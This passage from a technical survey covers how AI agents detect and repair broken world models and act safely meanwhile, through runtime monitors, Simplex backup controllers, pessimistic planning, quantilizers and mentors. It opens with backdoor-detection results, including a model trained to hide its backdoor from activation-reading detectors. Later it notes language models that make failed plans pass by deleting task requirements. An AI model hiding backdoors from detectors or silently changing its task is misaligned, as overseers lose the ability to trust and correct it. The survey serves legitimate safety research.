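On image classifiers, the method averaged a score of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four data sets, and the best of seven other methods averaged 0.83. The score combines the attacks prevented with the ordinary accuracy lost, where 0.5 is no better than doing nothing and 1 is perfect. In one language model, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC there was 0.98, and the best rival's was 0.76. The method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read its activity.

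These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use. For the image results, Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score, which a user without labelled attacks can't do. Attackers had also tampered with 5 percent of the training images. When they tampered with 0.1 percent instead, the method's score fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best rival. The method takes more computation than reading a network's activity, and it needs examples where the network is known to have worked normally.

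Rare events are a problem here too. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would, on average, rank a single triggered input below about 200 of 10,000 normal ones.

### Breakdowns that detectors miss

In some breakdowns, every observation looks normal until the harm occurs. As the delivery firm's truck approaches the low bridge, it passes each junction on time, and the street looks like many others. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes finds a mismatch only once the truck has stopped or hit the bridge. Inspecting the planner doesn't help, because it chose this route the same way it chooses good ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that robots can also fail abruptly and without clear warning after a subtle change in their surroundings.

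Other breakdowns involve something that nobody measures. If a detector's observations have the same probabilities with and without a breakdown, then

P(alarm | breakdown) = P(alarm | no breakdown)

If a breakdown doesn't change what an agent observes, a detector that raises false alarms 1 percent of the time will catch only 1 percent of such breakdowns. Better calculations or more evidence of the same kind won't improve that rate. The agent needs a new kind of observation. For example, if a calendar service has changed, the agent can read back the event that the service saved.

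The observation needed to detect a breakdown may arrive late. Suppose customers' addresses look the same as before, but customers have started to reject parcels left in lockers. A test that examines only the addresses can't detect this. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) detects such changes in the link between inputs and outcomes by using scores that take the correct outcome into account. However, a firm may not learn of a rejected parcel for days. A goal can also become ambiguous while every prediction stays accurate, which is why Armstrong proposed splintering as a separate alarm.

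Finally, an agent may notice an anomaly and explain it away, as the robot agents did with the transparent lid. A separate detector helps because its score doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. But someone still has to respond to the alarm, and neither pilot of Flight 447 mentioned the stall warning. If only 1 percent of alarms are real, ignoring one is usually right, so frequent false alarms make people and agents more likely to ignore a real one. *EMPIRIC* stops the plan by default after a mismatch, so the agent has to decide what to do before continuing, though it can still blame the wrong cause.

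## Repairing the abstraction

A detector can show an agent that its model is wrong, but not how to change it. To repair an abstraction, the agent has to find the missing detail that now matters and add it to the model. This is much easier if a more detailed model already contains that detail. Otherwise the agent has to use the way its plan failed to infer what is missing, and usually several explanations fit.

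### Refinement with a ground model

Engineers who verify computer chips use a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A chip has too many states to search one by one, so a program merges them into fewer abstract states. The abstract model allows a step from abstract state A to abstract state B if the chip can step from some state in A to some state in B. This means the model allows everything the chip can do, and some things the chip can't. If no abstract path leads to an error, the chip can't reach that error. If one does, the program has to check whether the chip could follow it.

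Planning works the same way, with a goal in place of the error:

1. Search the abstract model for a path to the goal.
2. Follow the path in the ground model. Start with the real starting states S₁. At each step, let Sᵢ₊₁ be the ground states that the system can reach from Sᵢ and that belong to the next abstract state on the path.
3. If the last set isn't empty, the plan works. If some Sᵢ₊₁ is empty, the abstract plan has no concrete version, and the fault lies in the abstract state that contains Sᵢ.
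4. Split that abstract state, so that the ground states in Sᵢ are separate from those that can take the next step. Then return to step 1.

Suppose the delivery firm has a ground model that records every vehicle's location and height, and an abstract model that records only its location. A truck 3.8 metres tall has to get from the depot to the hospital, either under the low bridge or by the longer ring road.

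| Attempt | Abstract plan | Where the check fails | What the program splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot, bridge, hospital | The truck can't go on from the bridge | "At the bridge", into tall and low vehicles |
| 2 | Depot, bridge as a low vehicle, hospital | The truck can't arrive at the bridge as a low vehicle | "At the depot", into tall and low vehicles |
| 3 | Depot as a tall vehicle, ring road, hospital | Nowhere | Nothing |

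One split isn't enough because the abstract model still merges all the vehicles at the depot. Some of them are low, so the model allows the truck to leave the depot and reach the bridge as a low vehicle.

A state can sometimes be split in several ways. Suppose the firm also owns a 3.5-metre truck that isn't used on this trip. The split has to separate the 3.8-metre truck from the vans, but the 3.5-metre truck could go with either. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the refinement with the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so their program uses a quick rule instead. It would put the 3.5-metre truck with the vans, although that truck can't pass under the bridge either. The program would correct this only when it planned a trip for that truck.

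The loop always ends if the ground model has finitely many states. Clarke and colleagues tested it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two other verification programs had failed to handle. Their program needed three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

The method can restore only details that the ground model contains. Unlike a chip's designers, who have the complete circuit, an agent in the open world has no complete model.

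### Editing the model after a failed plan

Without a ground model, the agent has to find clues in the failure itself. Fiona McNeill and Alan Bundy's Ontology Repair System, published in 2007, is a planning agent that relies on other agents for services. When another agent refuses a request, the system looks for surprising questions that agent asked beforehand. Suppose the delivery firm's program tries to book a hospital's loading bay, and the hospital's program asks for the truck's height before refusing. Nothing in the firm's model explains that question, so height may be a missing precondition. The repair can also change the ontology, for example by adding a currency to every price, and the agent may then have to translate its goal to match.

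A bridge provides no such clue. HYDRA, which Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, works only from the difference between what it predicted and what it observed. They built versions of it for three simulated domains:

- CartPole++, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright
- Science Birds, a version of the video game Angry Birds
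- PogoStick, where a Minecraft character gathers and trades materials to make a pogo stick

HYDRA plans with explicit rules and numbers, such as the strength of gravity. After carrying out a plan, it simulates the same plan in its model and computes an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

Here n is the length of the recorded run, and γ is below 1 so that small errors accumulating late in a plan count for less. The designers adapt the score to each domain and set a threshold by hand. If C exceeds the threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair made up of edits, each of which raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed amount. It simulates the old plan with the edited model, recomputes C, and continues until C falls below the threshold. The search favours repairs that lower C with few edits. A faster version changes only one number per repair, which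 assumes the failure has a single cause.

In the CartPole++ test, the cart became ten times heavier after the seventh of 30 episodes. The correct repair takes nine edits, which raise the cart's mass in the model from 1 to 10. Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair, with a neural network trained on the original game, and with a copy of that network that kept learning. They conclude that HYDRA adapts to certain kinds of change after few interactions. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) also reports very quick adaptation in CartPole. Quick adaptation makes sense here because HYDRA has to correct only one number, while the network has to relearn how to balance the pole.

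HYDRA can miss a change and never start a repair. In Science Birds, its detector for unexpected rewards had an AUROC of 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but was close to chance for five of the nine changes tested, including a storm that blew the birds off course. Some missed changes are harmless. HYDRA mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one, but could still play the game.

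The designers also decide in advance which numbers HYDRA may edit. HYDRA could correct the bridge's clearance on the firm's map from 4 metres to 3.2, but it couldn't add clearances if the map had none. Karni and Vierø's rule for new possibilities wouldn't help either, because it applies only after the agent has thought of the possibility.

### Learning a new concept from a failure

A robot can often get past a failure without repairing its model. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help a simulated household robot when a step fails. The language model checks whether the step matters, then looks for something the robot should have done first, and then for a substitute. If the robot finishes its plan without completing the task, the language model can add more steps. With GPT-4o, success on a benchmark's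 unseen tasks rose from 22 to 31 percent. But the robot doesn't remember what went wrong, so if it has to empty a full sink before putting a cup in it, it will still try to put a cup in the next full sink without emptying it first.

ReSYNC, a system that Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) present in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, turns a recovery into knowledge for future plans. The robot starts with concepts and skills that are enough for simple tasks, such as moving a hammer with nothing in the way. Then it gets tasks that make it fail, such as taking a hammer from a drawer that is only partly open. It learns from these failures in two stages:

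1. By trial and error, it learns a skill that leads to a state from which its planner can finish the task. In this case, it learns to pull the drawer open.
2. It learns concepts that describe when this skill is useful and what it changes, such as "the drawer is open". It adds them to the preconditions and effects of its skills.

The planner can now open a drawer before reaching for something inside. It can also open one before putting something in, although the robot learned the skill while trying to take something out.

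Several concepts may explain the same recovery. Whenever the robot successfully took the hammer, both "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" were true. A planner using the second concept would lack the rule that an empty drawer must be open before the robot can put something in it. ReSYNC therefore simulates extra scenes, including some where the drawer is open but empty, to distinguish the two concepts.

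Li and colleagues compared ReSYNC with a robot that had the same recovery skills but used them only after a failure. They also tested a version that learned concepts without the extra scenes. The table gives success rates after the first stage of training for both familiar and new arrangements of the objects.

| Task | Recovery only, familiar | ReSYNC, familiar | Recovery only, new | Concepts without extra scenes, new | ReSYNC, new |
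|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered drawer | 68% | 95% | 1% | 59% | 96% |
| Transport over ice | 71% | 92% | 0% | 44% | 76% |
| Blocked stacking | 75% | 73% | 4% | 70% | 76% |
| Rearranging a room | 0% | 59% | 0% | 48% | 57% |

In the first three tasks, the robot that only recovers from failures did fairly well in familiar arrangements but almost always failed in new ones. It had the right skills, but its planner couldn't determine when to use them. In a test with a real robot arm, waiting until something failed was sometimes too late. The arm had to build a tower from Lego blocks, one of which was stuck in the corner of a box. If it tried to insert that block without first repositioning it, the arm could no longer recover.

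The robot in ReSYNC gets a lot of help. People choose training tasks that cause useful failures, and the robot practises in a simulator it can reset, so it has something close to a ground model during training. Li and colleagues also assume that the robot can detect a failure and identify the object responsible. This assumption removes much of the work of diagnosis, which was the main obstacle for the best agents in Xie and colleagues' robot experiments.

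### Language models that write the model

A language model might suggest a missing concept without such training, because the text it learned from includes the fact that bridges have limited clearance. It can also write the concept into an explicit model for an ordinary planner to use.

In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o detailed planning models and asked it to write simpler ones for a stated purpose. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb, and even more when it had to merge a sequence of actions into one. It was better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the facts those actions depend on and change. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model might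 do better.

Planning software and human experts checked the results, but Banihashemi and colleagues didn't prove that the abstractions were sound. An abstraction is sound if every plan that works in the abstraction has a detailed version that works too. Suppose a language model merges "drive down Mill Street" and "drive round the ring road" into "drive to the hospital", with no preconditions. The merged action works for vans but is unsound for a truck without a ring-road permit. A checker can detect this only if the detailed model includes the bridge and the permit.

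A language model can also make a failed plan succeed by changing the task. In the delivery problem, for example, it could delete the requirement that the truck reach the hospital. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes an agent that repairs faulty models in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, by rethinking their abstraction. To prevent such changes to the task, its instructions require it to preserve every hard constraint and, if the problem contradicts itself, to record that instead of "silently changing the task".

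Some mismatches require no new concept, because the facts have changed but the rules haven't. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents REALM, which keeps an editable 3D model of a robot's surroundings. It predicts how the robot's next action will change the scene, then corrects the affected part of the model so that later plans start from the new layout. This would help a robot that has just moved a chair, but not one that has the right layout and doesn't know that a chair can tip over.

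### When several repairs fit

Suppose the truck gets stuck on Mill Street, and the firm considers three repairs to its map. The table shows what each repair predicts for other trips down the street.

| Repair | The same truck tomorrow | A van | A low truck loaded with sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street is closed | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck |
| The street is closed to heavy vehicles | Stuck | Gets through | Stuck |
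| The street is closed to tall vehicles | Stuck | Gets through | Gets through |

The smallest repair is to mark the street as closed on the map, which already records which roads exist. This keeps the truck away from the bridge but also sends every van on a detour. A search that favours few edits, as HYDRA's does, would choose this repair if the truck's failed trip were the only evidence.

The firm's records of van trips would rule out that repair but might not distinguish weight from height. If all its tall vehicles are heavy and all its low ones are light, both remaining repairs predict every trip correctly. Suppose the dispatcher then asks how to get the truck down Mill Street. Under the weight repair, removing half the cargo would be enough, but an enclosed truck is just as tall with half its cargo, so it would get stuck again. The weight repair is a patch because it corrects the model's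 predictions but leaves the model wrong about the effects of actions.

HYDRA could make a similar mistake with its cart. Acceleration equals force divided by mass, so if we ignore the pole, a cart ten times heavier moves exactly like one pushed a tenth as hard. The pole makes the two motions slightly different, so precise measurements could distinguish them. HYDRA can make either repair in nine edits, since the force in its model starts at 10 and changes by 1 at a time. If someone then installs a motor known to push with a force of 20, the model with the correct mass of 10 predicts an acceleration of 2, while the model that still has a mass of 1 predicts 20.

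When a repair can change the form of the model, even more repairs fit the same observations. *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning* (Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to learn new formulas for the effects of actions. In its example, an action used to add 1 to a quantity x₁, but after a hidden change it adds x₂ + 1. The agent tries the action when both quantities equal 1, and x₁ becomes 3. The formulas x₁ + 2, x₁ + x₂ + 1 and 3x₁ all fit this result. If the agent tries again with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the formulas give 4, 8 and 6, so one well-chosen observation is enough to tell them apart. But if x₂ always stays at 1, the agent may never discover that it matters, just as the firm's van records couldn't show that height mattered.

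Considering more formulas requires more data. With three quantities, a linear formula has four numbers to estimate, and one that also includes squares and products has ten. With 20 quantities, the counts rise to 21 and 231. Aharoni and colleagues therefore let their program choose between simpler and more complex formulas according to how well they fit. They also found that planning improved even when the program hadn't learned the exact change, so better plans don't prove that a repair is correct.

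Sometimes a planner can continue with only a patch to its model. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the planning model so that the failed action produces the state the agent observed. The agent can then plan from that state. For the truck, the rewritten action would be "drive on and remain at the bridge". This is accurate for that one attempt but doesn't explain why the truck stopped.

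### Testing a repair

To distinguish a repair from a patch, the agent needs cases where the two make different predictions. The firm could send a low, heavy truck down Mill Street, or measure the bridge without risking a vehicle. ReSYNC's scenes with an open but empty drawer serve the same purpose. In the drawer task, adding such scenes raised success from 59 to 96 percent in new arrangements and from 69 to 95 percent in the familiar one. The patch therefore did more harm in situations unlike the original failure.

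When many repairs are possible, it helps to choose tests that rule out as many as possible. Suppose eight are equally likely. If each test rules out half of those that remain, three tests are enough, whereas checking them one at a time could take seven. *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011) applies this idea to sets of logical statements that contradict one another. Its program asks a person questions whose answers rule out possible diagnoses. For one such set, about transportation, a few questions eliminated hundreds. Rough estimates of each fault's likelihood were enough, as long as they didn't make the true fault look very unlikely. However, *Query strategy for sequential ontology debugging* (2010) points out that such a diagnosis identifies only which statements to remove, so someone still has to work out what to add.

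An agent can also test its diagnosis by acting on it. In an example from *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, an agent finds that a light bulb is broken and has it repaired, but the bulb still doesn't light. The agent can then infer that a power surge must have damaged something else too. If it had stopped after finding the broken bulb, its diagnosis would have been incomplete, even though it explained everything the agent had seen so far.

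The repaired model should also still work in cases the old one handled correctly. A new skill can make an old concept unreliable, as when a robot learns to push a block aside and accidentally moves a nearby drawer. ReSYNC therefore retrains its old concepts whenever it learns new ones. When Li and colleagues turned off this retraining in the block-stacking task, success fell from 67 to 28 percent in familiar arrangements and from 84 to 47 percent in new ones.

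These tests can only compare repairs that someone has thought of, under the conditions in which they run. If the firm measures the bridge in July, it can rule out weight and add the correct clearance to its map. But packed snow raises the road in January, so the map may need another repair then.

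## Acting safely before the abstraction is repaired

An agent that suspects its model is wrong may need days to repair the model, and it has to act in the meantime. The delivery firm can't keep its truck off the road until someone has measured every bridge in town. It needs a way to limit the harm before it knows which detail its map leaves out.

### A stopping rule and its flaw

Suppose that stopping the truck costs 5, mostly in lost time, and that driving on could cause harm that costs 1,000. If the chance of that harm is p, driving on costs 1,000p on average. The truck should therefore stop when

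1,000p > 5, or p > 0.5%

This rule can justify stopping for an unreliable alarm. If only 1 percent of alarms are real, but the harm follows every real one, p is 1 percent after an alarm. Stopping is then the right choice, even though it is unnecessary 99 times in 100.

But the agent normally calculates p with the model it has begun to doubt. The navigation program assigns zero probability to low bridges, so it calculates p = 0 for a collision with one and would keep driving however great the harm.

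The firm could add an estimate from outside the model. Let q be the chance that the model has broken down, and h the chance of harm if it has. Then

p = (1 − q)p_model + qh

If p_model is 0 and h is 20 percent, the truck should stop once q exceeds 2.5 percent. But for a new kind of breakdown, the firm has no records from which to estimate q or h. Several methods depend less on these numbers, though each needs its own assumptions.

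### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers often protect a complicated controller with a simple one. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a primary controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to prove it safe. A monitor checks its commands, and a simple backup controller takes over when a command would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can guarantee safety.

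Suppose the backup controller only brakes. A truck moving at speed v, with braking power a, can stop within a distance d if

v² ≤ 2ad

At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 19 metres to stop. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the truck's position and speed one step later. If the truck could still stop in time from there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup controller brakes. The truck therefore never enters a state from which it can't stop in time, however bad the primary controller's commands are.

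The guarantee depends on the monitor's model instead of the primary controller's. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real system differs significantly from that model. On ice, where the truck decelerates at only 1 m/s², it needs about 96 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² will brake far too late. A designer can make the monitor assume the weakest braking in some range, but the range has to include the real value.

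The monitor also has to represent the danger. One that measures only the distance to the vehicle ahead would let the truck drive into the low bridge. A sensor that measures the clearance ahead could trigger the brakes in time, even if neither the map nor the navigation program included bridge heights. Simplex is therefore most useful when a danger is easier to recognise than all the mistakes that could lead to it.

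A system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

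Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system doesn't intervene during landing or refuelling, or when something it relies on has failed. One pilot warned that a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore let it act only when a collision is less than about 1.5 seconds from becoming unavoidable, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted. It locates the ground using stored terrain data, so an error in that data could make it fail.

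Later versions of Simplex relax some of its requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in charge for good once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the primary controller after its mistake and then returns control to it.

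*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested such a design on a realistic model of a small power grid. The design kept the grid within its safety limits even when an attacker tampered with the neural network's inputs, and switched controllers only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same protection for controllers built with large general-purpose AI models.

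### When stopping is dangerous

A backup controller needs somewhere safe to take the system. A truck can usually brake and wait, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might make it circle in clear air. A spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids other craft.

The stopping rule can include the danger of stopping. If a truck that stops in the road has a 0.2 percent chance of an equally bad crash, the average loss from stopping is 7 instead of 5, and the threshold for p rises to 0.7 percent. But the 0.2 percent figure also comes from a model. The Cruise taxi pulled over because its software's description of the scene left out the woman underneath it, so the omission that made a fallback necessary also made the fallback fail. On Air France 447, the fallback was to hand control to a crew who had no training for that situation.

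A fallback is safer if it doesn't depend on the part of the model in doubt. If the bridge data in the truck's planner is in doubt, stopping before the bridge is a better fallback than taking an unfamiliar detour, which may also have low bridges.

### Planning for the worst plausible goal

Sometimes the agent's goal is in doubt rather than its predictions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, not as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the true reward and w̃ the written one, then

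P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training])

A larger β means a more reliable designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are plausible.

In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot can't rule out either. It therefore samples plausible rewards and picks the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest, which keeps it off the lava.

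Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained the robot on maps of dirt and grass, then tested it on maps that were 5 percent lava. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

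The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that the robot should ask its designer about such cases. The method also works only if its hypotheses include something close to the true reward. If the robot could score terrain only by adding up the terrain's red, green and blue values, probably no available reward would describe what the designer wants.

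Another weakness of worst-case planning is that its choice can depend on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the delivery firm's program cannot determine whether "delivered" means that a parcel has left the van or that the customer has it.

| Plan | Reward if leaving the van counts | Reward if the customer must have it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locker | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Door | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The program chooses the door. If it instead measures each reward relative to the locker's, the locker scores 0 under both meanings, while the door scores −1 under one and +1 under the other, so the program chooses the locker. Its choice changes even though the ranking of the two plans under each meaning stays the same.

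The zero point therefore implicitly determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the robot measures rewards relative to its starting position, it tends to stay there. In the lava tests, it did best when it measured them relative to its usual behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best zero point to vary with the situation.

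### Pessimism about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its models of the world. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but this one starts with ordinary Bayesian probabilities. It selects its models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

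Suppose the agent has four models, with probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, and β is 0.95. It considers the first three. Driving down Mill Street is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third, while the ring road is worth 0.7 in all of them. An agent that averaged over its models would choose Mill Street, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. The pessimistic agent takes the ring road because its worst case among the three models is 0.7, while Mill Street's is 0.

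Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. For an event E, the chance that it does so is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens, then predicts no reward ever again. Until E happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, and any plan that causes E looks worthless in the worst case.

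This works even if the designer never thought of E, but it may require extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million and the designer wants the chance of E to be at most 1 percent, β has to be 0.99999999.

Such an agent might never do anything new. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They address this by adding a mentor, such as a person, who can act on the agent's behalf. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan would, and it always defers if every plan is worthless in the worst case. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes.

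The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can meet this assumption by including every computable world, but no real computer could run the resulting agent. The agent also has to be able to recognise the event from its past observations and its next action. If nothing in the delivery firm's records distinguishes the truck from a van, sending it down Mill Street doesn't look like a new event, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

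### Limiting optimisation

An agent can also reduce its risk by searching less hard for the best plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a quantilizer. It is meant for cases where the goal leaves out something people care about, as when an agent told to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash.

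A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the routes that experienced drivers choose. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random according to their base probabilities. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

E[harm from the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[harm from the base distribution]

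The bound covers every kind of harm, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose the drivers' usual choices lead to the harm of 1,000 once in 10,000 trips. With q at 10 percent, the chance of that harm is at most 0.1 percent and the average harm at most 1, but lowering q to 1 percent could raise them to 1 percent and 10.

In the earlier example, a planner with 20 routes always chose the one under the low bridge because it looked fastest on the map. If all 20 are equally likely in the base distribution, a quantilizer with q at 25 percent picks at random from the five that look fastest. It chooses the bridge route 20 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but still four times as often as choosing at random from all 20.

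The bound also depends on how safe the base behaviour is now, not how safe it was in the past. If van drivers took Mill Street on 30 percent of their trips, a truck that copied them would get stuck on 30 percent of its trips, even without optimisation. The firm could use routes from experienced truck drivers instead, but it may have no such records when the truck is new.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. With q at 50 percent, each choice can double the likelihood of harm, so ten choices in a row can make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If the agent chooses the whole route at once, the doubling applies only once, but it applies again each time the agent revises its plan along the way.

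### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never observes how risky an action was. It aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking less and less often.

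They first prove that this is impossible in general. An agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the agent faces a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and asks about only 1,000 kinds. In the rest, it guesses between two actions, and each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

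The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action from x′ in x may raise the risk by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and usually follows the prediction. It asks for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning.

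With these assumptions, both the extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as the number of steps grows, but this can happen slowly when situations have many features. If we ignore constants and logarithms in the bounds, then with one feature and a million steps, the extra risk is about 1 percent and the agent asks on about 10 percent of steps. With ten features, the extra risk is about 52 percent and the agent asks on about 72 percent of steps. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do better in practice. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent can do something similar in a Markov decision process, where it must also earn a high reward and its actions can permanently change what happens next.

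These assumptions suit low bridges as poorly as the assumptions for training in imagination did. L has to be very large, which raises the bound on the risk. The proof also assumes that the agent has all the information the mentor's choice depends on. If a driver sends vans down Mill Street but keeps the truck off it, a program without vehicle heights can't learn the difference.

Help may also come too late. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds a helper might take to answer, so it needs a way to stay safe while it waits. When the F-16 pilot passed out, the instructor ordered a recovery three times by radio, but the pilot couldn't respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call.

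A helper who can answer one agent in time may not be able to answer hundreds, as Waymo found when its taxis' confirmation requests surged during the power cut. More staff would help, and so would a fallback that many agents can use at once without blocking the road.

The agent can also become only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each trip has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one over 1,000 trips. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for the task if no nearly safe mentor exists.

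Asking a mentor "What would you do?" can also be safer than asking "Is this plan all right?" Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never take a dangerous series of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, an experienced truck driver might avoid Mill Street out of habit but approve a plan that uses it.

Neither question helps if the person asked has the same gap in their knowledge. A dispatcher who looks at the same street map will recommend the same route, and the agent may become more confident in it. The firm would do better to ask someone with different information, such as the railway engineer who measured the bridge.
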